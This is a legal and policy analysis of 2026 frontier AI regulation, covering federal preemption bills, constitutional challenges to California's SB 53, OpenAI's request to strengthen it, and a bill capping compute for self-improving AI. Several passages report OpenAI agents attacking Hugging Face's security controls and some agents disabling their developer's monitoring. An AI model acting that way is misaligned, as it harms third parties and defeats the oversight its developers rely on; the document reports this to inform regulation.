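In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would also have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That would have covered SB 53, the RAISE Act and any revival of SB 1047. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

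The same two members' FRONTIER Act is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast, section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The bill would preserve generally applicable law, state rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' own purchasing rules.

California could lose SB 53, which has a maximum penalty of $1 million, because the three areas include most of what it requires. But Bonta could presumably continue his suit against OpenAI, which could cost the company far more, because negligence, unfair competition and public nuisance law apply to everyone. A state duty of care written specifically for AI developers also doesn't clearly fall within any of the three areas, though a judge might doubt that Congress meant to forbid incident reports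 while allowing bans on release. If the word "new" means obligations that a state creates after the federal law, SB 53 would survive.

Trahan has since moved toward allowing stricter state laws. On 19 November she published a summary of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. It can be hard to tell which law does. Suppose the federal law gives developers three days to report an incident and requires no audits, while a state gives them 30 days but requires an audit every year. A court that compared the laws provision by provision would keep the state's audit requirement and discard its deadline. A court that compared them as wholes would have to decide whether the annual audit protects people more than the shorter federal deadline.

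Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day. The bill, which Jacobs called "a floor – not a ceiling", would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a dangerous model, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

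Senate negotiators have considered bringing back the standard that California gave up. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a federal duty of care. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court.

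The Senate plan would create a stronger power to stop a release than anything in SB 1047, under which California's attorney general would have had to persuade a judge. The Senate plan would put that burden on the developer. It would also override state AI laws, so a national duty of care could displace the disclosure laws that states passed after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained such a duty. But the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the bill the most likely route to action that year but still expected "a rocky road".

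Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) suggests that the election could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump can still veto a bill, and in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with letting every state add its own requirements. Developers should probably plan to obey both California's and New York's laws for at least the first part of 2027.

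### The interstate commerce argument

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has not acted. A law that favors local businesses over outsiders usually fails. SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat local and out-of-state developers alike, so a challenger would have to show that the burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded the local benefit. Andreessen Horowitz made that argument about SB 1047.

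That argument has been hard to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court let a California pork law stand in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The law banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs.

A disclosure law is easier to defend than the pork ban, because a developer can write one framework and publish it for the whole country. A ban on release is more burdensome. Developers generally sell the same model everywhere, so a company that could not release one in California might withhold it from the other 49 states as well. The argument is therefore stronger against SB 1047 or the June 2025 RAISE text than against the enacted laws. It would probably have failed even against those bills, because a state has a strong interest in preventing mass death.

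### The compelled speech argument

SB 53 is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than SB 1047's duty of care, because the amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. SB 53 requires companies to publish a safety framework, while a duty of reasonable care requires them to take precautions, which need not involve speech.

Under the test the Supreme Court set in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are lenient toward laws that require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. A model's release date and supported languages surely qualify, but a company's assessment of whether its model might help somebody kill thousands of people may not, because it is partly an opinion and experts disagree about it.

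The federal appeals court that covers California ruled against the state in two similar cases in 2024. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* made social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court thought both requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies give opinions on contested subjects. Businesses had to give the *NetChoice* assessments only to the attorney general, on request, so SB 53's summaries of the risks from internal use of AI models might be open to a similar challenge even though they are confidential.

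California has a good answer, which is that both of those laws concerned opinions about other people's lawful speech. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it tests whether its own product can help make a nerve agent, which is more like asking a chemical manufacturer about toxicity. The company also decides what to put in its framework. These points should be enough to defend the framework requirement, though the state's position is weaker on the duty to summarize catastrophic risk assessments. The two rulings do not bind the federal courts in New York, so the RAISE Act could fare differently.

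If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the state would have little left to enforce, because SB 53 penalizes companies mainly for breaking promises it requires them to write down. The ban on false statements would be more likely to survive a challenge, since the First Amendment gives misleading commercial claims little protection. SB 1047 also required publication, but a court could have removed that requirement and kept the duty of reasonable care in force.

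A duty of care could also face a First Amendment challenge. In the Garcia case, Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech, which the judge was not prepared to accept at that early stage. A developer whose model had explained how to spread a pathogen might try the same defense. Still, the First Amendment and the FRONTIER Act together threaten disclosure requirements most and ordinary negligence law least.

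### OpenAI's request

On 21 August 2026, a month after it admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53. No major AI company had asked for changes to the law before, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI had not supported the bill until Newsom signed it.

The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. A duty to monitor would apply whatever a developer had promised in its framework, and a court would have to decide how much monitoring was enough, which would partly restore SB 1047's reasonable care standard.

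OpenAI's narrow definition of a serious incident covered conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This fits the Hugging Face attack well and would not require an injury. But it would not cover a model that wiped a hospital's records without revealing them, or one that disabled its own developer's monitoring, as some of OpenAI's agents were later found to have done.

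Critics were suspicious of the timing. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider observed that OpenAI could advertise its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI found the company's statement about supporting SB 53 "a little funny", given how it had behaved at the time. But he welcomed the request itself, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

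OpenAI's request for more regulation could also serve its commercial interests. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Darren Kimura, head of the software company AI Squared, says that expensive new duties could form a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI made much the same point to Newsom a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state requirements: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Kimura added that the safeguards might be necessary anyway.

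If the new duties applied only to large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in revenue, they would do little to shield those companies from startups, because early-stage companies would be exempt. OpenAI may have been thinking more about its large competitors. It said that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would impose similar expense and delays on Google and Anthropic. That is self-interested, but self-interest is a poor reason to reject the proposal, because a law that binds every large developer also removes the advantage of skipping the safeguards.

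OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become the national standard. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wants a federal law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company, pointed out that some of the firms now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. The request also reached Sacramento in the last days of the legislative session, leaving lawmakers very little time to act.

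### California's "speed limits"

The next proposal came from Bonta, who enforces SB 53, and Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator. They announced a bill to impose what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* called "speed limits" on AI development. Becker introduced the bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Its other sponsors are Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

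The bill is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. Large frontier developers would have to publish independently verifiable monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The bill would cap the computing power they could use to build more capable systems. The Office of Emergency Services could set limits, require a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay or restrict a company's internal use of models that automate AI research. The office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the office would adjust the caps every quarter.

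Compared with SB 1047, the bill would restore some kinds of control and leave others out:

| SB 1047 | Keeping Human Control of AI Act, as Data Governance Signal summarizes it |
|---|---|
| Duty to take reasonable care | None mentioned |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | No general ban; the state could delay internal use of models that automate AI research |
| Annual audit of compliance with safety duties | Independent verification of monthly computing reports |
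| Penalties of 10 and then 30 percent of computing cost | No penalties mentioned |

The name "speed limit" suits this kind of rule. A driver who does 80 in a 65 zone breaks the law even if the car has good brakes, and may be negligent at 60 in thick fog. Likewise, a developer that exceeded its cap would be in breach even if its research was safe, and could still be careless while staying under it. The state would avoid arguments about reasonable care, but only if it could choose a sensible number. Nobody has much experience of how much computing power makes self-improvement dangerous, so the first caps would be close to guesses.

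The bill's legal weaknesses differ from SB 53's. The monthly reports would consist mostly of figures, so they would be easier to defend as factual disclosure than an opinion about catastrophe would be. The caps require no speech but could slow products sold throughout the country, which would give a challenger a stronger Commerce Clause argument than SB 53 does. A federal law like the June draft would eliminate the caps, but one that set only minimum standards might not.

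KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package of other bills introduced on the same day, which would create safety standards, require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The shutdown plans resemble the "kill switch" that caused so much anger in 2024. The legislature starts work in January, when Newsom leaves office, so a new governor will decide whether to sign any of these bills.

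### Should transparency remain the core?

A state can keep the disclosure model and make it harder to evade, as Illinois has done. In 2026 it passed SB 315, the country's first law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California had removed annual audits from SB 53 the year before. An auditor can find a broken promise even if no employee reports it or victim notices it. The original FRONTIER Act would displace the audit requirement, along with other state rules.

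Two think tank reports from late 2026 defend starting with transparency. Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) calls transparency "the right starting point" and values it for holding developers to their own safety commitments. The December bill illustrates his worry about prescriptive rules, since a cap chosen in one quarter may make no sense two quarters later. Adjusting the cap every quarter would help, but only if the Office of Emergency Services could keep up with the companies it regulates.

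Singer, Bateman and colleagues write in a Carnegie Endowment report that SB 53 "will not, and should not" be the last word on governing advanced AI. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to prepare for recursive self-improvement. The group knew the subject unusually well. One member has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53's reports, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has moved to Anthropic.

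They argue for transparency because it produces evidence for later laws. Much evidence did appear in 2026, but the most important public evidence came from Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's statements and Bonta's investigation. SB 53 did not clearly require a report of the attack. This supports widening the duty to report, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues suggest. The evidence also weakens the argument for waiting, because lawmakers now know that developers can lose control of their agents during tests. Lawmakers could require developers to contain and monitor such tests without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

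In September the legislators behind the three state laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, urged the leading AI companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with outside verification. They said the agreement should not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. The companies would again write the terms themselves, but each would need its rivals' agreement, which SB 53 does not require for a framework.

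Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks must be. Requiring more detail would make companies' promises easier to check and harder to evade through vague wording. On its own, it would also give a cautious company another reason to promise less. Senator Gounardes's proposed minimum standards in New York would deal with that problem.
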